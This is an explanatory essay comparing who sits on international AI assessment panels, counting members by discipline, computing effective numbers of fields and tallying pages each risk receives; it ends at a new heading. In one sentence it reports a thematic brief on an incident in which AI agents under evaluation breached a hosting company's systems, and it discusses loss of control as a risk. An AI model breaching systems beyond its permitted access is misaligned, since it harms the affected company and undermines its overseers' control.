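# Disciplinary Balance on AI Assessment Panels: Machine Learning Researchers and Other Experts

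## The panels that assess AI, and what disciplinary balance means

Two international expert bodies now advise governments on what artificial intelligence can do and what harm it might cause. Their members review published research, debate what it shows and summarize their conclusions for ministers and diplomats, but do not run experiments themselves. The older body produces the *International AI Safety Report* ("the Report"), published in January 2025 and February 2026. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. The newer body is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the UN Panel"), whose 40 members the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Bengio is one of its co-chairs.

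Disciplinary balance is how a panel's seats and influence are spread across fields of knowledge. Computer scientists are the largest group on the UN Panel and prominent throughout the Report. The worry is that economists, social scientists, lawyers, security experts and people with experience working in hospitals or schools have too few seats and too little influence, and that some risks therefore get too much weight and others too little.

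### The International AI Safety Report

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead a synthesis of the science, and an interim version came out in May 2024, according to the UK government's page on the *International AI Safety Report*. The secretariat, the staff who organise meetings and collect comments, is based in Britain's AI Security Institute and has help from Mila, the Montréal institute that Bengio founded. Britain has agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until the project has a long-term international home (UK government, 2025).

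The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage those risks. General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, a narrower scope than in 2025. The rules of procedure in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) require the writers to stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations.

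Those rules contain little about fields. The Chair appoints writers "from a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise" and also picks a group of senior advisers. Each country invited to Bletchley nominates one person to the Expert Advisory Panel, as do the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies), and no rule specifies which field a government's nominee should come from. On the UK government's July 2025 list of advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, Brazil's nominee is a professor at an institute of mathematics and computer science, Canada's is the national chief science adviser, Japan's is the chief technology officer of Sony and the United States' is a government lawyer. More than half of the nominees held posts in governments or intergovernmental organisations. Whatever variety the group has comes from more than 30 separate decisions that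 nobody had to coordinate.

### The UN Panel

The UN Panel began as a proposal from a temporary advisory body that the UN Secretary-General convened in 2023. Member states took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly created the Panel by resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The Panel's main job, set out in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is to write an annual summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its work excludes military AI. Members can also write thematic briefs when they think one necessary. They present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested parties.

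The Assembly told the Secretary-General to run an open call and then recommend 40 members based on their expertise "in artificial intelligence and related fields", "an interdisciplinary perspective", and geographical and gender balance. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in the five weeks to 31 October 2025, according to the UN's *FAQ*. António Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that reviewers from the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office then assessed the applicants. The Assembly accepted the whole list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to the UN record of the vote.

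Some of these criteria are stricter than others. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The gender balance is easy to check, at 19 women to 21 men. "An interdisciplinary perspective" is harder to check because it could describe the Panel as a whole or each member. If it describes the whole Panel, 40 computer scientists would fail the test, but if it describes each member, a machine learning researcher who works on crop disease would easily pass. The Assembly also called the Panel "multidisciplinary", which favours the first reading, but it set no minimum for any discipline.

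The call for applicants leaned towards people who already worked on AI. *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary by the civil society project CADE, lists the fields sought as core AI, applied AI (in areas such as health, climate and the social sciences), and interdisciplinary areas such as ethics, governance and risk assessment. The social sciences therefore appear as an area in which to apply AI. The applicants were more varied, with backgrounds that included public health, child development and human rights, according to Arab News' *UN chief nominates 40 experts*. The UN's account gives the number of countries the applicants came from but not how many worked in each field, so it is hard to tell whether the selectors favoured people from computing or had more of them to choose from.

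The members held their first meeting on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The panel met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online before releasing its preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). On 21 September it published its first thematic brief, about an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief is about loss of control, the risk that AI systems come to act outside anyone's control, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's release page for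 its *Preliminary Report*.

### Describing without prescribing

Both bodies are supposed to describe evidence and leave the decisions to governments. This probably doesn't make their members' fields less important, for two reasons.

A panel's description of AI governance can shade into advice. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that a balanced approach to governance would combine binding law with softer instruments, and that a UN-based platform is "one promising option" for continuing dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists. A lawyer or a political scientist would have views on both statements, even though neither is an instruction.

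The second reason is that members choose which findings to include. Bengio told the General Assembly in June, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), that the members wanted to highlight the parts of the scientific literature that matter for policy decisions. Deciding which parts matter takes judgement. An economist and a machine learning researcher could agree on every finding in a set of studies and still disagree about which five belong in a summary. The thematic briefs leave even more room for judgement, because members also pick the subjects. In July they named the environment, child safety and governance instruments among the subjects they had in mind. The first brief to appear was about agents and loss of control, but a real incident prompted it, so the order is weak evidence of the members' priorities.

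### Who decides the wording

Panel members can have very different degrees of influence. For the Report's first edition, UK government rules gave the Chair the final decision on its scope, who joined the writing group and how the text was worded. When the Expert Advisory Panel could not agree, the Chair decided, and nominees who still disagreed could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues describe a slightly more collective arrangement, in which the writing team, led by the Chair, jointly had full discretion over the content and the nominees gave "technical feedback only".

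The 2026 team consisted of the Chair, two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the nominated advisers, 24 senior advisers and reviewers from companies and civil society organisations, and the writers took up their comments "where appropriate". The senior advisers included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, and the informal reviewers included the economists David Autor and Anton Korinek. Autor could point out that the pages on labour markets omit an important study, but the writing team would decide whether to include it. A measure of disciplinary balance that counts every name in the front matter therefore gives reviewers the same weight as writers, who have more control over the text.

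Advisers still have some power. A sharp comment from a famous economist is awkward to ignore, and a country's nominee can threaten to dissent publicly. But comments work best when the draft already covers their subject. Two advisers helped the Chair during the planning phase from February to July 2025, before there was a full text to review. People involved that early can presumably influence which chapters are included.

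The UN Panel is much flatter, partly because governments did not tell it how to work. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution, so the members have to write their own procedures. In the climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of member states writes the procedures. According to Bengio's June briefing, the members settled on seven themes, and each member ranked the working groups and chose the one where their expertise seemed to fit best. All members could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. Each group had a volunteer facilitator with no extra say, and a small editorial group of volunteers handled urgent decisions on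 the text.

Formally, that gives all 40 members the same influence, but in practice those with more time must have more, since most members had two or three meetings a week for an unpaid position. A head count of the whole Panel would also hide gaps in expertise within the seven thematic groups. One group covers economic implications, but the official biographies mention economics for only one member, a former chief economist of a Singaporean investment fund, so people from other fields must have done much of that group's work.

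Deciding by consensus gives a lone lawyer or philosopher some power to keep a sentence out of a report, but less power to get one in. Ressa told the Assembly that when 40 scientists have to agree "you build toward the center", and that the report was the floor of their concern and not the ceiling. Even the power to keep a sentence out is limited, because the report claims only broad consensus and no member has to endorse every point.

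The two bodies also have people in common. Besides Bengio, the UN Panel's Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to the 2026 Report, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee on its advisory panel. Amandeep Gill, the UN's nominee on the same advisory panel, coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, which does not direct the Panel's scientific work. The UN Panel's preliminary report also cites the 2026 Report repeatedly, for instance on the "evidence dilemma", the problem that policymakers must act before the evidence is in. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate groups of experts would be.

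### What makes somebody an economist or a computer scientist

Ressa described the UN Panel to the Assembly as a group of physicists, philosophers, computer scientists, journalists, doctors, lawyers and economists. Whether that description is fair depends on whether "discipline" means the field a member trained in, the post they hold now, or the subject they research. On these panels, the three often differ for the same person.

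The UN's *Panel Members* page lists many people whose work spans more than one discipline. Bilal Mateen trained as a physician and is now the chief AI officer of PATH, a global health organisation. Leslie Teo, a former chief economist, leads AI products at AI Singapore, including a large open-source language model. Aleksandra Korolova is an assistant professor of computer science and public affairs at Princeton who studies the societal impacts of AI. Melahat Bilge Demirköz is a professor of physics whose centre uses AI models to analyse radiation in space. Counting members by discipline means putting each person in one category, even though Mateen is both a doctor and an AI specialist, and Korolova both a computer scientist and a scholar of AI's effects on society.

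Which answer is better depends on how one thinks a discipline affects judgement. If the concern is habits of mind (what somebody accepts as evidence, which journals they know how to read), then training matters most, and Teo is an economist. If it is incentives and daily colleagues, a member's current job matters more, and Teo runs an AI product team. Oweke's remark that four of the 40 members hold their main position at large US technology firms relates to this second concern. If the concern is whether anybody on the panel knows the literature on, say, children's use of chatbots, then members' research subjects matter most.

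A panel member's current post is the practical place to start when classifying them by discipline, since short biographies usually give it and often leave out the degree. Computer science, machine learning, data science and AI engineering overlap so much that it makes sense to group them as computing fields. A hybrid researcher holds a computing post but does work that is partly social, legal or human-centred. Korolova is one, and so is Rita Orji, a professor of computer science who works on human-centred and equitable AI. The UN Panel has enough hybrid researchers that its apparent balance changes depending on whether they are counted as computing experts.

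The UN groups the members' backgrounds by area of work on AI: core technical AI; applied AI, safety and infrastructure; and AI policy, ethics and impact. This doesn't help much in judging disciplinary balance, because a computer scientist and a philosopher who both write about fairness would presumably fall into the last group.

### Membership, emphasis and cause

Biographies can show who sits on a panel, with the difficulty just described. The emphasis of the panel's report can be measured from the text alone, for example by counting the pages given to each risk. Whether membership causes emphasis is a separate and much harder question. If a panel has many computer scientists and its report spends many pages on technical risks, that alone does not show that the computer scientists caused the emphasis.

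One obstacle is that a panel's mandate and scope also determine what goes into its report. The mandate is the task and limits set by the panel's creators. Even if the UN Panel consisted entirely of specialists in the law of war, it would have to leave out autonomous weapons. Scope is the set of subjects a given report covers, and the people in charge may choose it for reasons that have little to do with their own fields. Bengio said the 2026 edition was narrower because frontier risks are especially uncertain, so careful analysis adds more there, and because the UN Panel would look at the wider picture. One can doubt that these were the only reasons, but counting the disciplines on the panel cannot show that there were others.

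A report's subject may also influence who writes it, rather than the reverse. The Chair of the Report decides its scope and appoints its writers, so a report on frontier risks may attract people who study those risks. The UN Panel is a clearer case of members choosing the subject, because they were in place before they agreed on their seven themes. But the resolution lists topics for the Global Dialogue, from human rights to open-source software, and that list may have influenced their choice.

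Comparing the two reports does not help much either. The bodies behind them share Bengio and several other members but differ in mandate, procedure, timetable and the rest of their membership, and any of these differences could explain a difference between the texts. A panel that changed its members but kept its task would provide better evidence, as would an experiment in which differently composed groups judged the same material.

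## Counting the members by field

Counting a panel's members by field requires a rule for people who could fit more than one. A workable rule assigns each person exactly one field, starting from their current post. Professors and researchers go in the field of that post, so a professor of computer science counts under computing fields even if she started out in linguistics. Members who run an organisation, a programme or a product go in the field of their highest degree, because it is hard to tell from a title like "chief AI officer" what its holder knows. If the degree doesn't make the field clear, they go in the field of their main work over their career.

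### The UN Panel

By this rule, 31 of the 40 people in the UN's official biographies work in computing fields. Two are physicists, Melahat Bilge Demirköz and Román Orús. The other seven are Maria Ressa (journalism), Mark Coeckelbergh (philosophy), Sonia Livingstone (media and children's rights), Bilal Mateen (medicine), Andrei Neznamov (law), Leslie Teo (economics) and Awa Bousso Dramé (geography).

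When Ressa presented the preliminary report, she spoke of physicists, doctors and economists, according to a United Nations transcript. The Panel has more than one physicist, but only one doctor and one economist.

Even the classification of the one economist is debatable. GIC's *Leslie Teo*, a profile by the Singaporean investment fund where he was chief economist, lists a doctorate in economics and finance from the University of Rochester and a career that began at the International Monetary Fund. AI Singapore's *Dr Leslie Teo* describes his later work building up data science at the ride-hailing company Grab and then running data projects at an insurer. He now manages AI products. The rule counts him as an economist because his post is managerial and his doctorate is in economics, but he has had several employers since he last worked as one.

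Neznamov is easier to classify. He works on AI governance at Sberbank, a Russian bank, and *Team of contributors* (2025), a list on a Russian AI ethics website, lists him as having a PhD in law. He still publishes in law journals. In *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* (2025), Neznamov, Chache and Churilova analyse how Russia regulates AI.

Dramé is harder to place. The UN calls her a "Scientist in AI" and the chief executive of CoastGIS, a research institute she founded. Her doctorate used machine learning, geochemistry and environmental economics to study how the shoreline of the Senegal estuary changed over time, according to Faculty for the Future's *Dr Awa Bousso Drame*. OceanExpert's *Dr Awa Bousso Drame* lists the degree as "Ocean Sciences, GeoAI". Geography seems the better label, since she studies the coast and machine learning is one of her tools, but computing would not be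 wrong.

Jian Wang belongs in computing, although his first degree could have placed him outside it. That degree was in psychology, according to Alizila's *Wang Jian Has His Head in the Cloud*, but he then took a doctorate in engineering, spent nine years at Microsoft and founded Alibaba's cloud business. Haitao Song also belongs in computing. His UN biography does not mention a discipline, but Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026) describes a career in AI, robotics and technical standards. Martha Palmer has a joint affiliation in computer science and linguistics, and Orús is both a professor of physics and the co-founder of a quantum computing company.

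Another count, made when the Assembly appointed the Panel, gave almost the same result. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, found "a clear bias towards computer science and engineering", two physicists, and one member each from philosophy, environmental sciences, psychology, English, law and medicine. If that list is complete, the other 32 members are in computer science and engineering. Most likely, Livingstone is the psychologist and Ressa the English graduate, in which case the two counts disagree only about Teo.

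### The effective number of fields

The Panel has members from nine fields, which sounds like a lot. But a panel with 32 computer scientists and one person from each of eight other fields would also have nine, and so would a panel split almost evenly among them. The effective number of fields is a measure that takes the size of each group into account. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of each field, and it works out like this for the UN Panel:

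- Computing has 31 of 40 members, a share of 0.775. Squared, that is 0.6006.
- Physics has 2 of 40, a share of 0.05. Squared, that is 0.0025.
- Each of the seven other fields has 1 of 40, a share of 0.025. Squared, that is 0.000625, and seven of them make 0.0044.
- The sum is 0.6075, and 1 divided by 0.6075 is about 1.65.

The result would be 1 if all 40 members came from one field and 9 if the nine fields had equal shares. The sum of the squares is the chance that two random picks from the panel come from the same field, when the same member can be picked twice. Here that chance is 61%.

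Depending on how the doubtful cases are classified, between 73% and 88% of the Panel works in computing, and the effective number of fields stays below two. If everyone with "AI" in their job description counts as computing, Teo, Mateen, Neznamov and Dramé move into that field, which then has 35 members, and the effective number falls to 1.3. If every doubtful case is instead classified outside computing, with Wang as a psychologist and Palmer as a linguist, computing has 29 members and the effective number is 1.9. Both classifications are a stretch, but they are reasonable outer limits.

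### Splitting off the hybrid researchers

The result depends much more on whether computing counts as one field. Korolova and Orji are two of seven hybrid researchers on the Panel. Hoda Heidari at Carnegie Mellon has a joint appointment in machine learning and societal computing, and Juho Kim researches how people interact with AI. Alvitta Ottley specialises in human-computer interaction, and Mennatallah El-Assady runs a lab on interactive visualisation. Anna Korhonen directs a Cambridge centre for "human-inspired" AI, but she is the least certain case because much of her research is on language technology.

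With these seven hybrid researchers as a separate group, computing has 24 members. The squared shares now add up to 0.3975, and the effective number rises to about 2.5.

The boundary could easily be looser. The UN's biographies also connect Qinghua Lu, Teresa Ludermir and Balaraman Ravindran with "responsible AI", Vukosi Marivate with data science for social impact, and Maximilian Nickel with the democratic governance of AI. Adding these five brings the number of hybrid researchers to 12 and the effective number to 3.1. However, "responsible AI" is a weak signal because it can cover anything from the sociology of welfare systems to a software checklist.

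| Coding of the UN Panel | Members in the largest group | Effective number of fields |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with an AI job title in computing | 35 | 1.3 |
| Main rule | 31 | 1.65 |
| Every doubtful case outside computing | 29 | 1.9 |
| Main rule, with seven hybrid researchers apart | 24 | 2.5 |
| Main rule, with twelve hybrid researchers apart | 19 | 3.1 |

A critic of the Panel can therefore quote 1.65 and a defender 2.5 or more, and both figures are correctly calculated. The higher one reflects a real difference in expertise. Kim and Ottley know a literature on how people use software that a specialist in optimisation algorithms probably doesn't, and a panel of 31 such specialists would be narrower than this one.

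But very different changes can produce the same effective number. If the UN had replaced six of the 31 computing members with a sociologist, a political scientist, an anthropologist, a historian, an education researcher and a criminologist, the effective number would be about 2.5, the same as after relabelling seven existing members. The replacements would add six literatures that nobody on the Panel now works in, whereas relabelling adds no expertise and only reveals some breadth that the broad category hides. The hybrid researchers also do not fill the most obvious gaps. An expert on human-AI interaction is no more likely than other computer scientists to know labour economics or the law of liability.

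### The 2026 Report

The Report's contributors do such different jobs that they can't be counted as one panel. The best match for the UN Panel is the group of 24 senior advisers, who are also eminent people from many countries, although they comment on the text and do not write it. Bengio and colleagues list the advisers' employers but not their fields, so classifying them by field depends on what each is known for.

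Seventeen of the 24 members work in computing or engineering. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, as well as John McDermid, an engineer who specialises in software safety. The other seven are the economist Daron Acemoglu, the political scientist Helen Margetts, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, two lawyers (Vidushi Marda and Lee Tiedrich) and two technology policy specialists (Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment).

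Squaring the group sizes gives 289 for computing, 4 each for law and policy, and 1 each for economics, political science and sociology, 300 in all. Dividing 576, the square of 24, by 300 gives an effective number of about 1.9. Two of the 17 in computing look like hybrid researchers: Susan Leavy, who works in a school of information and communication studies, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who writes mostly about AI's effects on society. Counting them as a separate group raises the effective number to 2.4. The advisers are a little more varied than the UN Panel on the main rule and about as varied when hybrid researchers are counted separately. With groups this small, changing one or two names would erase the difference.

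The Report's writing team is more mixed and harder to code. Of its 34 members, including the Chair, 19 are affiliated with a university or an academic research institute. The other 15 are independent or work for think tanks, non-profit organisations and similar bodies, where job titles seldom correspond to a discipline. Roughly a third to a half of the team works in computing. Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers, is a philosopher, as is Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Cameron Jones is a cognitive scientist, Sam Manning studies labour markets, and Richard Moulange and Nicole Wheeler work on biological risks.

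The team's members come from varied disciplines, but several of their employers are similar. Forethought, the Centre for the Governance of AI, SaferAI, Apollo Research and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience all have people on the team, and all work on severe risks from advanced AI. A philosopher and a biologist from these organisations may well agree with each other more than two computer scientists from different universities would. A count by field leaves out this shared focus, which could affect the text more than whether Prunkl's doctorate was in philosophy.

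The reviewers include more economists and psychologists. The 71 informal reviewers the Report thanks by name include the economists David Autor, Anton Korinek and Kevin Bryan, and the psychologists Sander van der Linden, Jon Roozenbeek, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell. Their fields match the parts of the Report on labour markets and on influence and manipulation, so the team presumably asked specialists to check chapters it had already planned. Legal expertise also comes mostly from reviewers. None of the writers' employers is a legal organisation, but the Institute for Law & AI and two other centres for law and technology reviewed the draft as civil society organisations.

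The government nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel don't suit a count by field, because some of their jobs don't correspond to any discipline. On the UK government's July 2025 list, Italy's nominee is easy to classify as a legal expert for a state secretary, but the list also includes a director general of foreign relations at an industry ministry and a deputy head of innovation.

### Who is missing, and who serves twice

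Security is the least represented field on the UN Panel. Only one biography mentions it, that of Lior Rokach, who researches machine learning for cybersecurity, among other applications. No member specialises in biological weapons, terrorism, organised crime or international security. The Panel's mandate covers only the non-military domain, which explains why there are no arms control experts, but misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists is non-military too. The Report has a similar gap among its senior advisers, but fills it with Moulange, Wheeler and the computer security researcher Vasilios Mavroudis on the writing team.

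Law and economics are thinly covered on the Panel because each has only one member, and one person can't cover a discipline. Neznamov's recent work is on AI regulation in Russia, which is some way from liability, competition or international human rights law. Teo's background is in macroeconomics and investment, whereas many of the disputes about AI and jobs belong to labour economics. The Panel has no members from political science, sociology, anthropology, education or history. The Report's advisers include a political scientist and a sociologist, but no philosopher, psychologist or doctor.

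Machine learning researchers, in contrast, often belong to the same networks. Korhonen, El-Assady, Bernhard Schölkopf and Piotr Sankowski are all members of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers (ELLIS, 2026). ELLIS has as many people on the UN Panel as law, economics, medicine and philosophy combined.

The four people who have served on both international bodies (Bengio, Ludermir, Schölkopf and Ravindran) all come from computing. No economist, lawyer or social scientist on the UN Panel had a named role in the 2026 Report, so any experience carried from one body to the other comes through computer scientists. This may be partly chance, since 31 of the 40 members are from computing, and four members picked at random would all be from computing about one time in three.

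### Two European groups

The European Union has convened two such panels, with different results. The more recent is the scientific panel under Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Its 60 members advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, and can alert it to systemic risks.

The legal criteria in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) specify multidisciplinary experts, with "expertise pertaining to applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality, as appropriate". The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) omits those words from the matching criterion and instead refers applicants to a list of eight areas: model evaluation, risk assessment methods, technical safeguards, misuse, cyberattacks, the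 security of AI companies' own systems, dangers that emerge from models' behaviour, and measuring computing power.

Most of these areas are technical. Social and legal expertise appears within them, with "economic impact analysis" and "fundamental rights assessments" both listed under the evaluation of models. Applicants had to show expertise in only one area, so a human rights lawyer could qualify, but the call did not guarantee that any would be selected.

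The European Commission describes the EU panel's members as "leading technical experts", but they also include at least three legal scholars (Céline Castets-Renard, Michèle Finck and Maarten Herbosch), the economist Jakub Growiec, the philosopher Judith Simon, and Halldóra Mogensen, a former member of Iceland's parliament. Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu work on biosecurity, and several others work on computer security. Computing and AI safety still dominate, but the EU panel covers security much better than the UN Panel does, as one would expect when two of its eight areas are about cybersecurity and a third includes chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Listing the problems a panel must deal with seems to bring in specialists more reliably than asking for "an interdisciplinary perspective", although such a list is easier to write for a body that helps to enforce one law.

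It is also easier for the Commission to justify a more technical panel because it set up a second body alongside it. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), this Advisory Forum has members from academia, civil society and industry, and the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent roles in it. The UN Panel has no such partner for expert advice, so gaps in its membership are harder to justify.

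Personal networks also overlap here. The University of Cambridge counts five current or former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence on the EU panel, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems counts another three of its own. Bengio is the only person on both the EU and UN panels, but the EU panel's links to the Report are much closer. Ten of its 60 members are listed as contributors to the 2026 Report: Bengio as Chair, Fredrik Heintz as a senior adviser, Maksym Andriushchenko and Charlotte Stix as writers, and six informal reviewers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh.

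The earlier European group was the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission set up in 2018 and which wrote the EU's ethics guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was a member. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 of its 52 experts from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and complained that there were "Only 4 philosophers". AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* also counts 23 company experts and four ethicists, but adds three people from lobbying associations, which brings industry to half of the group. These critics objected mainly to the balance of employers, which a count by discipline would have missed because it would have put a lawyer from an aircraft manufacturer in the same category as a lawyer from a consumer organisation.

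Four of the European group's 52 members were philosophers, or about 8%. The UN Panel has one among 40, or 2.5%, an even smaller share than in the group Metzinger criticised. The comparison is a bit unfair to the Panel, because the European group's job was to write about ethics and the Panel's subject is much wider. The Panel's one philosopher, Coeckelbergh, was also a member of the European group. He and Metzinger later wrote an article together, *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, whose introduction raises the question of whether the ethicists had been only a fig leaf.

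### Seats and influence

The European group shows how little influence a seat can carry. According to AlgorithmWatch, the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" disappeared from the final guidelines and were replaced by softer language about "concerns" and "tensions". Metzinger objected, but the text went out anyway. Eight philosophers instead of four might have kept the red lines in, but the companies would still have had 23 seats, and the extra four philosophers might not have agreed with him. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of and also the best in the world on the subject.

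Under a panel's rules of procedure, most members may have no part in a given text. The EU regulation lets the Commission appoint one rapporteur and two contributors for a task, so three people out of 60 could draft an opinion. A formal alert about a dangerous model needs a majority of the whole panel, so the disciplinary balance behind an alert could differ from that behind an opinion. The UN Panel discloses less about who did what. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that without an account of how the members chose and ranked topics, readers cannot tell whether a topic's prominence reflects a considered judgement or "the composition of the Panel".

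A head count also gives every member of a field the same weight, however much they know. Livingstone has published 23 books and is an international authority on children's lives online. On that subject, the Panel is probably better off with her than with three sociologists who had each written a paper about it. Someone who counts as an economist may also not have kept up with economics.

People in the same field also disagree, sometimes more than people in different fields. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could cause human extinction, while Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a member of the Report's writing group, argue that AI is better understood as a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread. All four count as computing. Economists disagree too. Acemoglu has predicted modest productivity gains from AI, and Korinek has modelled scenarios in which growth accelerates enormously.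 Replacing three of the UN Panel's computing members with economists would raise its effective number of fields to about 2, but the effect on its reports would depend greatly on which economists were chosen.

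## How much space each risk gets in the reports

If the mix of fields on a panel affects its judgement, the finished reports should show some sign of it, and the simplest to look for is the number of pages each risk gets.

Page counts are a rough measure of how much importance a report gives a risk. A section can be long because there is a lot of research to summarize, because the subject takes more explaining, or because it includes charts, and one subject can appear under several headings. A long section can also be reassuring. Bengio and colleagues devote eight pages of the 2026 Report to loss of control, more than to any other risk, but write there that the systems of the time posed no immediate danger of it.

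Placement can matter more than length, because far more people read a headline or a summary than page 80. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story about the UN Panel's preliminary report, has catastrophic risk in its headline, but the warning takes up one paragraph of the report's three-page executive summary. Page counts are still useful because anyone can repeat them and they don't depend on how a reader judges the tone of a passage.

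### The risk chapter of the 2026 Report

The 2026 Report's chapter on risks has 51 pages of text (pages 45–95). It covers malicious use, which means people using AI to do harm, in 26 pages (51%), malfunctions in 13 (25%), and systemic risks in 12 (24%). Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from the widespread use of very capable AI across society and the economy.

The chapter's eight sections are fairly even in length. Loss of control has eight pages. Influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and human autonomy have seven each. AI-generated content and crime, reliability, and labour markets have five each. Every section has to include updates, evidence gaps and challenges for policymakers, so a very short one would be hard to write. The most important decision is therefore which risks get a section.

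One way to look for the influence of computer scientists is to sort the risks by the field that would normally study them. Cyberattacks, reliability and loss of control belong most clearly to computing, and they take up 20 pages, or 39% of the chapter. The other 31 pages cover crime, persuasion, weapons, work and people's ability to think for themselves. This sorting is debatable, since loss of control is partly a question about institutions, and a computer scientist can write about persuasion. But the range of risks shows that the panel cared about more than technical faults.

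The next chapter, on managing risks, is almost as long, at 49 pages. Technical safeguards and monitoring take up 12 of those pages, and "societal resilience" takes up eight. Some risks therefore get more attention than their own sections suggest, especially those that developers can reduce by changing a model.

### What changed between the editions

The first edition, which the UK government published in January 2025, had 13 sections on particular risks, while the second has eight. Those 13 sections filled 87 pages. This count excludes eight pages on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) because the 2026 edition moved that subject to the chapter on managing risks.

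| Subject | Pages in 2025 | Pages in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use (four sections) | 26 (30%) | 26 (51%) |
| Loss of control | 10 (11%) | 8 (16%) |
| Reliability | 4 (5%) | 5 (10%) |
| Labour markets | 9 (10%) | 5 (10%) |
| Human autonomy | none | 7 (14%) |
| Bias, environment, privacy and copyright | 29 (33%) | none |
| Global research divide and market concentration | 9 (10%) | none |
| Total | 87 | 51 |

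The shares can mislead. Coverage of loss of control shrank by two pages, but its share of the chapter rose by four percentage points because other subjects were no longer in it. Malicious use went from less than a third of the chapter to more than half without gaining a page. The two editions also have different layouts, so their pages hold different amounts of text.

A fairer comparison includes only the subjects that both editions cover, which fill 49 pages in 2025 and 44 in 2026. Loss of control falls from 20% to 18% of these pages, malicious use rises from 53% to 59%, and labour markets shrink the most, from 18% to 11%. So loss of control did not gain space at the expense of the other subjects that were kept.

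Bengio and colleagues are open about the move to "emerging risks". A footnote names bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the issues that the 2025 edition also addressed. Those four took up 29 pages, exactly a third of the earlier chapter. The footnote does not mention two other sections that were dropped, one on the gap between countries in AI research and one on what happens when everybody depends on AI from a few companies.

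The Report's leaders chose the narrower scope in 2026, although their mandate had not changed. Under the same mandate, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had covered energy use, privacy, copyright and market concentration. The governments' declaration at Bletchley could support either scope. As Bengio and colleagues point out, it emphasized risks at the frontier of AI but also recognized effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

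The Report's leaders left those broader concerns partly to the UN Panel. Planning for the second edition ended a month before the General Assembly created the Panel, and the Panel got its members the month the Report came out. If the leaders settled the scope during planning, they were counting on a body that governments had promised but not yet set up.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers only some of the dropped subjects. In its preliminary report, the members discuss bias and privacy several times, mostly as human rights issues. The environment had the longest section in the 2025 Report, at 11 pages. In the panel's report, it shares a section with security and gets one of that section's six key points. The members also list it as an evidence gap, and they mention copyright only in passing. They wrote this preliminary report in about four months, so later ones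 may cover more. But as of July 2026, the two newest reports together contained less on AI's environmental impact than the 2025 Report alone.

### The writers changed too

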